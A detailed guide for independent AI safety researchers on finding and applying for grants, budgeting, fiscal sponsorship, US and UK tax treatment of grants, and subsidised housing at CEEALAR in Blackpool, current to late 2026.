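# Offices, housing and fiscal sponsorship for independent AI safety researchers

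## How independent researchers find and apply for grants

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people who do it for a living work at universities, AI companies or non-profit research organisations. Independent researchers do the same kind of work without such a job and live on grants or savings. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" more loosely, to mean research outside the leading AI companies. The $7.5m that OpenAI committed to such research went to a fund that pays universities and other host organisations, not people working alone.

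Besides a salary, an employer gives a researcher a payroll that deducts tax, a desk, computing and nearby colleagues who will read a draft. It can sponsor a visa, and it is a legal body, often a charity, to which a foundation can send money. An independent researcher has to buy these things, borrow them or do without, and a grant by itself supplies only cash. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 by running AI safety courses, now makes grants. Under the agreements for its *Career Transition Grants*, the money is a fellowship grant, with no employment or contractor relationship. Such a grant brings no payroll and cannot replace the job offer that a sponsored work visa requires.

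### Who funds individuals at the end of 2026

Much of the older advice on finding grants points to programmes that have since closed. For years, researchers usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which came out of the effective altruism movement. From 2017 the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m, or roughly $42,000 each, according to its parent body, EA Funds. Its grantmaking slowed well before it closed in August 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November, reports 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 and only 20 in 2025. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's departing head gave legal friction as one reason for leaving, saying that grants to individuals were among those that created disproportionate work and risk for the charity that housed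 the fund.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, ran the other well-known programme for individuals until 4 September 2026, when it handed the programme to BlueDot. Its *Apply for Funding* page still listed the programme that November, but applicants should apply directly to BlueDot. Coefficient accepts individuals for "capacity-building" work, such as training, events and mentoring, but that call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, excludes projects whose main purpose is direct research.

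These routes were open to a single researcher in November 2026:

| Programme | Usual sum | Time to a decision | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | The applicant |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | The applicant |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | An individual or an organisation |
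| Lightcone Commons | No set range | About 2 months after the deadline (first round) | The applicant, through a sponsor if the work is charitable |
| Manifund regrantors | $5,000–$50,000 (2025) | Varies; payment can follow approval within a week | The applicant, through Manifund |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000–$150,000 | About a week | The applicant, through Manifund |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days | An individual or a young organisation |

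BlueDot is the quickest of these. Its Rapid Grants cover a researcher's time, living costs, computing and travel, and are paid as a lump sum. The maximum is $20,000, but the mean is about $3,200. By late 2026 BlueDot had made 1,362 of them, totalling $4.3m. It favours people who have taken its courses or are active in the field. Career Transition Grants are a better fit for a year of research. BlueDot had made 84 of these, totalling $5.3m, or about $63,000 each. Recipients must work full-time and send weekly progress updates, and BlueDot generally will not pay for a degree. Recipients who take a full-time job must return any unspent money. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

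Less is known about the LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It accepts applications at any time and says it wants them from individuals as well as organisations. But it started with only about $1m, enough for about fifteen year-long grants of the size worked out below, and by 1 November it had not published any of its awards.

Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share one pool of applications, has far more money behind it, and its operators expect the first round to pay out about $45m. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides whose ranking to follow. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants don't need their own charity. The platform checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provides fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers the money. The second round closes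 in mid-December 2026, but the cutoff for applications is three weeks earlier, so a proposal sent in December waits for the next round. A few applicants hear back much sooner because some invited grantors have budgets they can spend immediately.

On Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, the money comes partly from regrantors, people who are each given a budget to award as grants. Thirteen regrantors gave $2m in 2025. Manifund was still raising money for its 2026 group when it published *Regranting in 2026* (2026), so fewer regrantors may have money for new proposals. The same post reports that in 2023, $25,000 paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who used the time to release a software library for studying the inner workings of models and who now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund chose that case for a fundraising appeal,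 so it is weak evidence about the average grant.

The GTR AI Safety Fund, a Berlin programme, opened in September 2026 with €50m to spend over three to seven years. It asks for a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. *Funding* (2026), a directory, listed three smaller funders as open in March 2026: the AI Alignment Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund and Emergent Ventures. Smaller funders open and close, so applicants should check each one again before writing a proposal.

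Some of the largest grants go only to institutions. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offered £50,000 to £1m per project in 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to be employed by a host organisation for the whole grant. Independent researchers could still apply, and AISI would usually pair them with a host to receive and manage the money. The grant could cover staff pay, materials, software and computing access, travel and a share of the host's office costs, but not training or lobbying. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, so the host had to cover each month's costs first. The project is now closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme unlikely in 2026. The data company Mercor's $5m safety fund, open since September 2026, also pays only the researcher's institution,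 which must be in the US or the UK.

### What an application contains

The application forms are short, and nearly all the work is in developing something to put in them. BlueDot estimates that applying takes 15 minutes for a Rapid Grant and 45 for a Career Transition Grant. Before the handover, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* required a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV and academic transcripts.

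The proposal opens with a research question narrow enough to answer in the time requested. It then sets out the theory of change, the field's term for the steps by which the work could reduce risk. The plan should include dated milestones and the points at which the researcher would drop a failing approach. BlueDot says it expects plans to change and looks for people who will notice when a change is needed.

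Track record matters a lot. BlueDot wants concrete recent action and work samples, though strong work from another field can count. AISI told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of having delivered relevant work. A sensible first step for someone without that evidence is a small Rapid Grant for a single experiment, which they can then cite in a larger application. BlueDot contacts referees later in the process, and only when their answer could change its decision, so they should be people who have seen the work closely and know they may be contacted.

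Applicants often don't say what they would do with only part of the money they request. This matters on Lightcone Commons because each funder decides how much of a project's budget to support. If one funder will support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. A proposal that explains what the first $35,000 would achieve, for example, helps funders decide how much to give.

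Reviewers' criteria overlap a good deal. AISI scored proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, and a proposal had to pass on all five. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists theory of change and track record among the main factors, although the fund currently supports only projects it finds itself. For its small grants, BlueDot looked for work already in progress, a specific cost holding it up and a reason to think the work matters (*We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*).

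Funders differ more on the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without their money. Coefficient warned that it might turn down promising people who could get equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot asks only what the grant would change and does not require that the work be impossible without it. An honest, specific answer works for both, such as that the applicant would otherwise do the project in the evenings and finish a year later.

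### Odds and delays

Where funders publish the number of both applications and awards, the success rate has been below one in twelve. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), a July round that offered $5,000 to $50,000 and required no legal entity, made 33 awards from 581 applications, or 5.7%. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round of 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 awards from more than 800 applications, or at most 7.5%. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers Astral Codex Ten's general-purpose programme, records 42 awards from 654 applications, or 6.4%.

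These rates are at best a rough guide for an independent researcher. The AISI applicants came from 466 institutions, and BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund, the most likely sources for one person, don't publish how many applications they reject. A rejection can also reflect a lack of money more than a judgement on the work. The grantmaking.ai reviewers endorsed 91 projects, nearly three times as many as the $1m funded. At AISI, most applicants were rejected at the first stage, but more than half of the 101 on the shortlist won funding.

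Decision times also slip. In November the Transformative AI Fund warned on its form that replies would be slower than usual, and EA Funds had said at the launch that the first months would not go smoothly. Even a round that keeps to its timetable takes a while. The Long-Term Future Fund set a deadline of 15 February 2025, promised decisions by 31 March and planned to pay in April.

### A twelve-month budget

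The example below is for one researcher in an expensive city such as London. The prices and tax rate are illustrative assumptions, which a real applicant should replace with local figures. The researcher needs $3,000 a month to live on after tax and expects to lose 25% of personal income to tax. A shared-office desk costs $500 a month. Computing and software cost $4,000, and travel to two conferences costs $3,000. A 10% reserve covers exchange costs, price rises and experiments that need repeating.

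The sum to request is:

(L ÷ (1 − t) + E) × (1 + r)

where L is living costs after tax, t the tax rate, E the research expenses and r the reserve. Here $36,000 ÷ 0.75 gives $48,000 of personal income before tax. Research expenses add $13,000, and the reserve brings the total to $67,100, close to the mean Career Transition Grant.

| | 12 months, expensive city | 6 months, expensive city | 12 months, cheaper city |
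|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $36,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| Tax | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Desk | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Computing | $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Travel | $3,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Subtotal | $61,000 | $31,500 | $43,000 |
| Reserve (10%) | $6,100 | $3,150 | $4,300 |
| **Request** | **$67,100** | **$34,650** | **$47,300** |

The six-month grant costs slightly more than half as much as the full-year grant, because most experiments need their computing early. It is also an option for a funder who can pay only part of the full-year request. In the cheaper city, living costs fall to $2,000 a month and the desk to $250, while travel rises because the researcher is further from everyone else. Overall, the request drops by $19,800. Each $1,000 cut from living costs lowers the request by about $1,470, because the tax and reserve on that money are no longer needed.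 On the same assumptions, six months in the cheaper city would cost $24,750, slightly above the ceiling for a Rapid Grant. A place at CEEALAR, the residential centre in Blackpool, would replace part of the living costs with support in kind.

The calculation assumes that the researcher can deduct the $13,000 of research expenses before tax. If the tax authority does not allow this, the request has to rise by about $4,300 before the reserve is added. The budget also leaves out a pension, sick pay and health insurance, which many employers provide. A researcher in the United States in particular would need to add health insurance.

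### Where applicants go wrong

The most expensive mistake is to ask for take-home pay. Suppose the London researcher requests $36,000 to live on plus $13,000 for expenses and forgets about tax. At 25%, the tax on the $36,000 is $9,000, and the remaining $27,000 lasts nine months. Adding 25% to the $36,000 is not enough, because tax then applies to the full $45,000 and leaves the researcher $2,250 short.

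Relying on one funder is risky even for a strong candidate, as people who had planned around the LTFF found in August 2026. If an applicant had a 6% chance at each of five funders and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one award would be about 27%. The real gain from applying widely is smaller, because reviewers see the same strengths and faults in the same proposal. But it takes little extra effort, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and one carefully written plan will serve for most of the forms. The applicant must tell each funder about the others. Coefficient could reduce a grant when a recipient gained other income, and grantmaking.ai required its grantees to report any other funding they received during the round.

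Many people also apply with too little runway, which is how long they can keep going on the money they already have. Under the timetable Lightcone Commons set for its first round, someone who applied on the last day would wait two months for a recommendation and up to another month for payment. At $3,000 a month, they would need up to $9,000 in savings, and more if they missed the deadline. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job instead. Because of the same wait, a researcher with a six-month grant who wants to continue without a gap should send the next application by the third month, often before the first results are ready to show.

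## Receiving the money: direct payment, fiscal sponsorship and tax

A funder can pay a grant straight to the researcher, as BlueDot does, or to a fiscal sponsor that takes the researcher on as a sponsored project. Direct payment is simpler. It carries no fee, and the researcher can spend the money as the grant agreement allows without a third party approving each purchase. But the researcher has to keep the accounts, work out the tax and save enough to pay it.

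Many donors can't or won't pay an individual, though. Private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts for money set aside for charity) often require their grants to go to a 501(c)(3) public charity, a type of US tax-exempt organisation. Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, gives this in its *FAQs* as a main reason to use a sponsor. It describes the alternative, founding a new charity, as complex, expensive and time-consuming. Ashgro has an interest in saying so, and a US organisation that expects to take in no more than $50,000 a year can apply for tax exemption on a short form. But the organisation still needs a board, accounts and annual filings, which is a lot to maintain for one person's one-year project.

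### Models A and C

Most sponsors use either Model A, in which the project becomes part of the sponsor, or Model C, in which the project stays legally separate and receives grants from the sponsor. The fees below are general US ranges from Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money | The sponsor, until it is spent | The sponsor, until it grants the money to the project |
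| Who employs the researcher | The sponsor | The project, if it has a legal entity; otherwise nobody |
| Who bears liability | The sponsor | Generally the project, though the sponsor must ensure charitable use of the money |
| Who owns the results | Usually the sponsor, unless the contract says otherwise | Usually the project, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Typical fee | 10–15% | 4–9% |

Under Model A, the researcher is on the sponsor's payroll but gives up some control. The sponsor's board has the final say over spending and direction. The project's balance also belongs to the sponsor, so the researcher could lose it if the sponsor got into financial trouble. A contract can soften these terms but cannot remove the sponsor's control. Petit's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that donors can deduct their gifts only because the sponsor is pursuing its own charitable purposes through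 the project.

Model C leaves the researcher in charge of the work, but the sponsor may reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, which is hard on someone without savings. People often use "fiscal sponsorship" to mean Model A alone, and the Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* reports that this causes confusion in applications, contracts and funding decisions. Researchers should first ask a sponsor which model it uses.

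The researcher and sponsor should also agree in writing on who owns the results. US copyright law normally gives an employer the rights to what its staff write as part of their job, so under Model A the sponsor could own a researcher's papers and code. Stanford Law School's *Fiscal sponsorship*, a set of sample documents, includes an intellectual property assignment alongside its Model A agreements. A researcher who plans to release software openly or take it to a later employer should settle ownership before signing.

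Suppose a donor wants to give $100,000 from a donor-advised fund to one researcher's project, and a Model A sponsor charges 7% of revenue. The fund sends the grant to the sponsor and names the project in the paperwork. The sponsor records the $100,000 against the project and takes its $7,000 fee, leaving a balance of $93,000. It then hires the researcher. Each month it pays the researcher's salary, after withholding income tax and the employee's payroll tax, and pays the employer's payroll tax on top. Computing and travel are paid for from the same balance, and the sponsor reports all the spending in its own tax filings.

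Some grants pass through more than one organisation before reaching the researcher. Cause IQ, a database of US charities, records a $144,650 grant to Ashgro from Manifold for Charity, the charity that runs Manifund. A researcher whose grant takes this route should ask whether both organisations deduct a fee.

Under Model C, the sponsor would instead grant the $93,000 to the researcher, who would face the same tax questions as someone paid directly.

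### AI Safety Support

For several years some independent researchers used AI Safety Support as their fiscal sponsor. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn founded it in 2020, according to CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile drawn partly from Australian charity records. Like its later clients, it first had to look for a sponsor itself, because two pledges, one from Canada and one from the United States, depended on the donations being tax-deductible. It later offered fiscal sponsorship, free health coaching, advice for newcomers, a newsletter and an online chat group. By July 2022 it had received $425,000 from three funders, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*.

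Hepburn announced an indefinite pause on 30 July 2023. The organisation had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. Hepburn confirmed that burnout and a lack of funds were both causes, and said that even with full funding they would not have wanted to be running the project when it next needed money.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the decision was late because the LTFF was short of money. Another donor, who could have paid for a whole year, had been holding back because they assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money and that the delay meant it had doubts about the project. Hepburn thought that better communication would have helped more than a faster decision. The lesson for applicants is to ask a slow funder whether the delay concerns the proposal or the funder's budget, and to tell other donors the answer.

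The Australian charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, remained open despite the pause and said it would continue to support its existing projects. According to CivicGraph, the charity's revenue rose from A$154,000 in 2021 to A$5.7m in 2023, when its surplus was only A$30,000. Most of the 2023 revenue was probably money for sponsored projects, which would explain why the charity could not pay for its own support work despite receiving millions. New applicants can't count on it as a sponsor.

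Hepburn went on to run Ashgro, which funds its operations team mainly from fees. Grantable, which compiles US tax filings, gives Ashgro's 2024 revenue as $4.2m. If nearly all of that was project money, fees of 5% to 10% would have brought in between $210,000 and $420,000. Relying on fees makes Ashgro less exposed to one late funding decision than AI Safety Support was, although the fees still depend on its projects winning grants.

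### Choosing among present sponsors

| Sponsor | Fee | What the fee applies to | Minimum size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | Project revenue | None stated; accepts single researchers | Not stated |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Project spending | $100,000 a year | Answer within two weeks of the first call |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Not stated | None stated | Not stated |
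| SparkWell | 7% when announced | Funds raised or received | None stated | Not stated |

Ashgro is the most natural choice for a researcher working alone. It generally uses Model A, works with projects in most countries and describes independent technical researchers with a grant as a strong fit. Its fee depends on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. As a US charity, it cannot support political candidates and can do only limited work to influence legislation. These limits matter more to policy researchers than to technical ones.

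*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* sets out the terms of Convergence Analysis, a research charity that also hosts a few outside teams. It wants projects that will start within six months and have strong funding prospects. Most individual researchers fall below its minimum. Even a $100,000 grant may be too small, because if the 7% fee is added on top of spending, the grant covers only about $93,460 of spending. But a fee on spending helps if a project ends early, because the researcher should owe no fee on money returned to the funder. If the fee is on revenue, the contract needs to specify what happens to the fee on returned money.

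Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers the broadest service, including recruitment, event planning and help with US and UK work visas. Its *Special Projects* reports 195 expressions of interest and 15 projects supported by the end of 2025. That ratio, 7.7%, is a poor guide to anyone's chances because some of the 195 may have withdrawn, failed to raise money or chosen another sponsor. The supported projects are large, so a lone researcher would be an unusual client. The programme had spent $19.7m on their direct costs, or about $1.3m each on average, and had brought in 114 staff.

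SparkWell, run by the charity Anti Entropy, is for projects that intend to become independent organisations within 6, 12 or 24 months, so it is a poor fit for someone who only wants to finish a year of research. Acceptance can depend on raising money. The AI Safety Research Fund, a proposed grantmaker, said Anti Entropy had accepted it on condition that it found initial funding. The 7% rate dates from SparkWell's launch, so applicants should ask for the current one.

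The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory updated in March 2026, lists more fiscal sponsors. The AI Alignment Foundation sponsors independent researchers, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works mostly with university groups, and Players Philanthropy Fund is a generalist sponsor with more than 600 projects. Lightcone Commons provides sponsorship with its own grants, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has advertised sponsorship to residents of its shared office.

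### Tax on a grant in the United States

A sponsor's tax exemption does not cover the researcher's pay. Someone on Ashgro's payroll pays income tax like any other employee.

A researcher who is paid directly owes income tax on the grant. The IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* says a fellowship grant is tax-free only if the recipient is studying for a degree, and only for the part spent on tuition, fees and required course materials. An independent researcher who isn't a student therefore counts the whole grant as income. No employer withholds the tax, so the researcher may have to make estimated payments during the year.

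It is harder to determine whether a grant is also subject to self-employment tax, the self-employed version of the Social Security and Medicare taxes that come out of wages. That depends largely on what the funder gets in return. The IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* gives the rate as 15.3% and the threshold as $400 in net self-employment earnings.

In *Marc W. Spiegelman v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1994), the US Tax Court considered a one-year fellowship of $27,500 from Columbia University. Spiegelman, a geologist, chose his own subject, had no duties and reported to no supervisor, and Columbia had no rights to the results. The court held that he owed no self-employment tax. The judgment also describes an older IRS ruling that a researcher did owe the tax. A government foundation had paid the researcher's salary for a project and kept rights in any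 patents, and the IRS treated the researcher as a self-employed contractor even though nobody directed the work.

Twenty years later, in *Harris He Wang v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), the court ruled against a graduate student. His father's company had won a federal grant to study heart disease and paid him $35,700 to do some of the research. Wang argued that the payment resembled a student research grant. The court found that the company had paid him for his work, and that it made no difference that the money came from a grant. The decision isn't binding in other cases, but its reasoning closely follows Spiegelman's.

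The tax form the payer sends doesn't determine how the money is taxed. Spiegelman won his case even though Columbia had reported his money as "nonemployee compensation", and Wang lost his even though his payer said it had reported the money as other income.

Most AI safety grants fall between these cases. The fellowship wording in BlueDot's Career Transition Grants helps, but those grants require full-time work and weekly updates, and Spiegelman had no comparable obligations. A researcher has a good claim to be exempt from the tax if the grant funds their own question and they keep the results. If the funder orders a particular tool or report for its own use, the payment looks much more like Wang's. It is worth asking a tax adviser to read the agreement, because the tax at stake on a year's grant can exceed $10,000.

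A researcher who argues that the grant is not business income will struggle to deduct computing and travel as business expenses, and so may need to request the larger amount mentioned with the earlier budget. Under Model A, the sponsor can pay these bills itself, so the money never becomes the researcher's income.

### Tax in the UK and across borders

UK rules leave more room for a grant to escape income tax altogether. HMRC's *BIM65151*, a page in the UK tax authority's internal manual, gives four situations in which a research grant to someone who isn't an employee can be taxable:

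- The recipient already has a profession to which the grant relates, such as freelance research.
- The recipient has made a vocation of research through a series of awards over several years, which HMRC considers rare.
- The grant is an annual payment, meaning a recurring sum that the payer is legally obliged to make and for which the recipient does nothing in return.
- The recipient provides significant services under an enforceable contract, such as a written report for the payer.

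A recent graduate with a single no-strings grant might fit none of these. That is less likely for an experienced researcher. HMRC's *EIM06265*, on awards from government bodies, treats fellowships for people who have finished their training as possible trading income, and as employment income only in the exceptional case where a contract of employment exists. For someone already in business, grant money for running costs normally counts as a trading receipt under HMRC's *BIM40451*, while money for capital items normally does not. Applicants should budget for tax until an accountant confirms that none is due.

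A researcher who lives outside the United States and takes money from a US funder needs to check two tax systems. Carnegie Mellon University's guidance for students says that taxable grants to foreign nationals who are not US tax residents are subject to US withholding unless a treaty exempts them. But the University of Oregon's *Scholarship, Fellowships & Grants* says the US does not tax a non-resident's grant from a non-US source. US rules generally treat a fellowship for work done abroad as foreign-source income, even when the payer is American. So a British researcher working in London would usually owe tax only in the UK, but should confirm before the first payment that the funder agrees and ask which form it needs. If the funder withholds tax by mistake, the researcher has to file a US return to recover it.

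A sponsor might hire the same researcher through an employer of record, a company that formally employs people in their own country on another organisation's behalf. Rethink Priorities hires this way outside the US and UK. Local payroll taxes then apply, and the researcher should ask who pays the employer of record's fees. Permission to work is separate from tax, and visitors to Blackpool in particular need to check it.

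### What is left of $100,000

The example below is for a US resident in 2026 with no other income and no research expenses. It leaves out income tax, health insurance, other benefits and state payroll charges.

According to Credit Karma's *What is self-employment tax*, self-employment tax applies to 92.35% of net earnings, so the tax on $100,000 is $100,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153, or $14,130. An employer and employee split the same 15.3%, paying 7.65% each. After a 7% fee, the sponsor has $93,000 to cover both the salary and the employer's share, so the salary is $93,000 ÷ 1.0765, or $86,391.

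| | Direct, with self-employment tax | Direct, without it | Salary through a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | – | – | $7,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | – | – | $6,609 |
| Gross pay | $100,000 | $100,000 | $86,391 |
| Researcher's payroll or self-employment tax | $14,130 | – | $6,609 |
| **Left before income tax** | **$85,870** | **$100,000** | **$79,782** |

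Before income tax, the sponsored researcher has $6,088 less than one who is paid directly and owes self-employment tax. At a 22% income tax rate, the gap narrows to about $4,650 because the sponsored researcher has less taxable income. If the direct grant is not subject to self-employment tax, the sponsored researcher has $20,218 less before income tax, but the directly paid researcher earns no Social Security credit on the grant.

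Each percentage point of fee reduces the amount the researcher keeps by about $858. The researcher would keep between $77,209 and $81,498 at Ashgro's usual rates, and $73,777 at Rethink Priorities' starting rate if that rate applies to the whole grant.

Applicants who know they will need a sponsor should include the fee in their budget. The London researcher in the earlier example would have to request about $72,150 ($67,100 ÷ 0.93) to have $67,100 left after a 7% fee.

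### When the fee is worth paying

Fiscal sponsorship usually isn't worth the fee for a single researcher with one funder that pays individuals. A salary of $100,000 a year is roughly $50 an hour, so a $7,000 fee equals 140 hours of work. Keeping receipts, making a few tax payments and filing a return should take far less time, even counting the hours worked to pay an accountant.

The fee makes sense when a donor can give only to a charity, because the researcher then receives either 93% of the grant or none of it. It can also make sense for someone who needs an employer for a visa or has money arriving from several funders on different terms. Ashgro gave examples of the work this can involve in a job advertisement: invoicing the UK government, checking whether expenses comply with the rules, and finding out why a set of grants wasn't arriving, then solving the resulting cash-flow problem.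 A researcher whose funder pays in arrears should ask whether the sponsor will advance the salary.

Fiscal sponsorship is more useful to a team than to someone working alone. The director of Epoch, a research group that Rethink Priorities used to sponsor, credits the sponsorship with saving hundreds of hours and making recent hiring rounds possible. Rethink Priorities chose that testimonial for its own website, but hiring several people in different countries is plainly a lot of work, and a solo researcher doesn't have to do most of it.

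Leaving a sponsor can be harder than joining one, so the contract should specify how much notice each side must give, whether the remaining money can move to another charity, how long the transfer may take, and who keeps the code, data and equipment. Under Model A, the researcher's job ends with the sponsorship, so the notice period is also the time they have to find another employer.

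## Living and working at CEEALAR in Blackpool

CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, supports researchers mostly with a room, meals and a desk rather than cash. It occupies a former hotel and the building next door in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, and houses about 20 people at a time.

Greg Colbourn bought the hotel with money made on cryptocurrency in 2017. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 1* explains that property in Blackpool was cheap because visitors had switched to holidays abroad and many hotels lacked permission to be converted into ordinary homes. Colbourn paid £130,000 for the 17-bedroom building and offered free room and board in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*. The EA Hotel opened in 2018 and became a registered charity in June 2020. Colbourn ran it without pay, mostly part-time, until July 2025, when Attila Ujvari became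 its first paid, full-time director.

CEEALAR exists to back people other funders turn down. It argues that funders sensibly look for a track record, and so miss career changers, researchers with unconventional ideas and founders whose projects are very new. It therefore makes a small commitment first, and a larger one only if the person does well. Staff live and work alongside residents, so they can see how someone works and copes with setbacks before deciding whether to extend the stay.

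A six-week first stay will cost about £1,550 under the 2026 budget, so CEEALAR loses little if it misjudges someone, while a funder that pays for a whole year in advance can lose tens of thousands. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, makes a similar case in a comment on Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, and adds that staff can help a project in trouble instead of ending the support. But staff who see residents every day can better judge whether they work hard than whether their research is good, which usually takes a specialist.

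### Applying and paying

The application form takes 30 to 60 minutes, and CEEALAR usually decides within 7 to 14 days. But it may hold an application until eight weeks before the proposed arrival so that it can choose a group of residents together. Applicants who have to give notice on a flat can email to ask for an earlier answer.

Applicants need no credentials, but their work must aim to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. CEEALAR looks for people who know what they are working on and why, can direct themselves and will take part in the community. Applicants must also explain what the stay would let them do that they couldn't do elsewhere. Under an earlier, broader test for stays over 30 days, a committee compared hosting each applicant with donating the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, and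 became more selective as the rooms filled up.

Grantees pay £0 to £900 (about $1,180) a month for a room and vegan food, depending on their means. The earlier budget for a cheaper city allowed $2,250 for living costs and a desk. Grantees have a private room or share with one other person, and they take turns cooking dinner. Residents still pay for their own travel, computing and personal spending.

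Some grantees also receive a stipend, which depends on need and may be taxable. Applicants can't count on one, since the charity's accounts, reproduced in *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, record only £2,994 of stipends in the year to October 2023.

People who can pay their own way can stay as "patrons" from £30 a night, or about £910 a month, which is almost the same as the highest grantee contribution. According to CEEALAR's 2024 update, patrons don't have to work on a relevant cause, so a researcher with savings may find this route simpler. A short visit is also a good way to try the place before applying for a longer stay.

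### Extensions and the one-year limit

Each extension can last up to 90 days, and CEEALAR asks for more each time.

| Stage | Maximum length | Total so far | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stay | 6 weeks | 42 days | A successful application |
| First extension | 90 days | 132 days | Fits in and isn't disruptive |
| Second extension | 90 days | 222 days | Has worked productively, preferably far more than they would have elsewhere |
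| Third extension | 90 days | 312 days | Is planning or already taking the next step |

The first extension therefore depends mostly on the resident's character, and a resident can stay for more than four months before productivity becomes the main test. The third extension is for people applying for jobs, grants or fellowships. Managers and trustees can make exceptions, including to the overall limit of one year. Former grantees can return only if they would not have spent more than half of the previous two years on a CEEALAR grant, so someone who stays for a year has to wait another year.

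### Visitor rules

CEEALAR says most grantees come without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, and it writes supporting letters on request. The UK normally admits visitors for up to six months, or about 182 days. A first stay and one full extension total 132 days, which leaves about 50 for the second extension. A visitor therefore can't stay a full year in one visit. Leaving briefly and coming back is risky because border officers can refuse entry to people who are in effect living in the UK through repeated visits.

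Visitors can't take a UK job or do freelance work for UK clients. Researchers can carry out research during a visit, but a career changer who is mainly studying may not clearly count as a researcher. A stipend is also a problem, because visitors generally can't accept payment from a UK source beyond reasonable expenses. Anyone offered a stipend should ask an immigration adviser before travelling. Many people who don't need a visa still need an electronic travel authorisation. These rules don't apply to British and Irish citizens, or to others who have the right to live and work in the UK.

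### What a place costs a funder

In its November 2025 appeal, CEEALAR gave its full 2026 budget as £270,000 for about 20 residents, or about £1,125 per resident per month. By this measure, a grantee who contributes £900 a month still receives a monthly subsidy of £225. So does a patron at the lowest rate, although the payment helps CEEALAR if the room would otherwise be empty.

| Period | Cost per resident-month | Basis |
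|---|---|---|
| 2018 forecast | £475 | £5,700 a year, including a modest stipend |
| Older website, undated | Under £1,100 | CEEALAR's estimate, including a modest stipend |
| 2023 | About £1,150 | $1,400, the figure donors discussed on Manifund |
| Year to October 2024 | About £820 | £165,577 spent, 56% of 30 places filled |
| 2026 plan | £1,125 | £270,000, 20 residents |

The forecast comes from NuMundo's *EA Hotel Blackpool*, a listing for the original hotel, and the 2024 spending comes from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*. The estimate of £820 assumes that the centre had the 30 places it had planned. With 25, it would be about £985. The centre's director was unpaid in 2024, whereas the 2026 budget has to cover a director's salary and new programmes. The charity owns its buildings, so none of these figures includes a market rent.

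Filling more rooms would lower the cost per resident. The trustees are aiming for 80% occupancy, or 24 residents in 30 places. On the same budget, each would cost about £940 a month, plus the extra food and heating.

The appeal's figures are inconsistent, however. It gives a funding gap of £330,000 for 2026, which is larger than the whole £270,000 budget, yet describes the gap as about 90% of the budget. That would imply a budget of roughly £367,000, or £1,530 per resident-month. Adding the £30,000 that CEEALAR wanted for its roof brings the £270,000 budget to only £300,000. The latest accounts end in October 2024, so they can't explain the discrepancy, and a funder should ask for the full 2026 budget.

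### Evidence that it helps

CEEALAR reported 66 grantees in 2025, up 36% from the year before. Hosting the same number on the 2026 budget would cost about £4,100 per grantee. According to the appeal, residents were 106% more productive than they would have been otherwise, and 89% considered CEEALAR more impactful than EA Global, the main effective altruism conference series.

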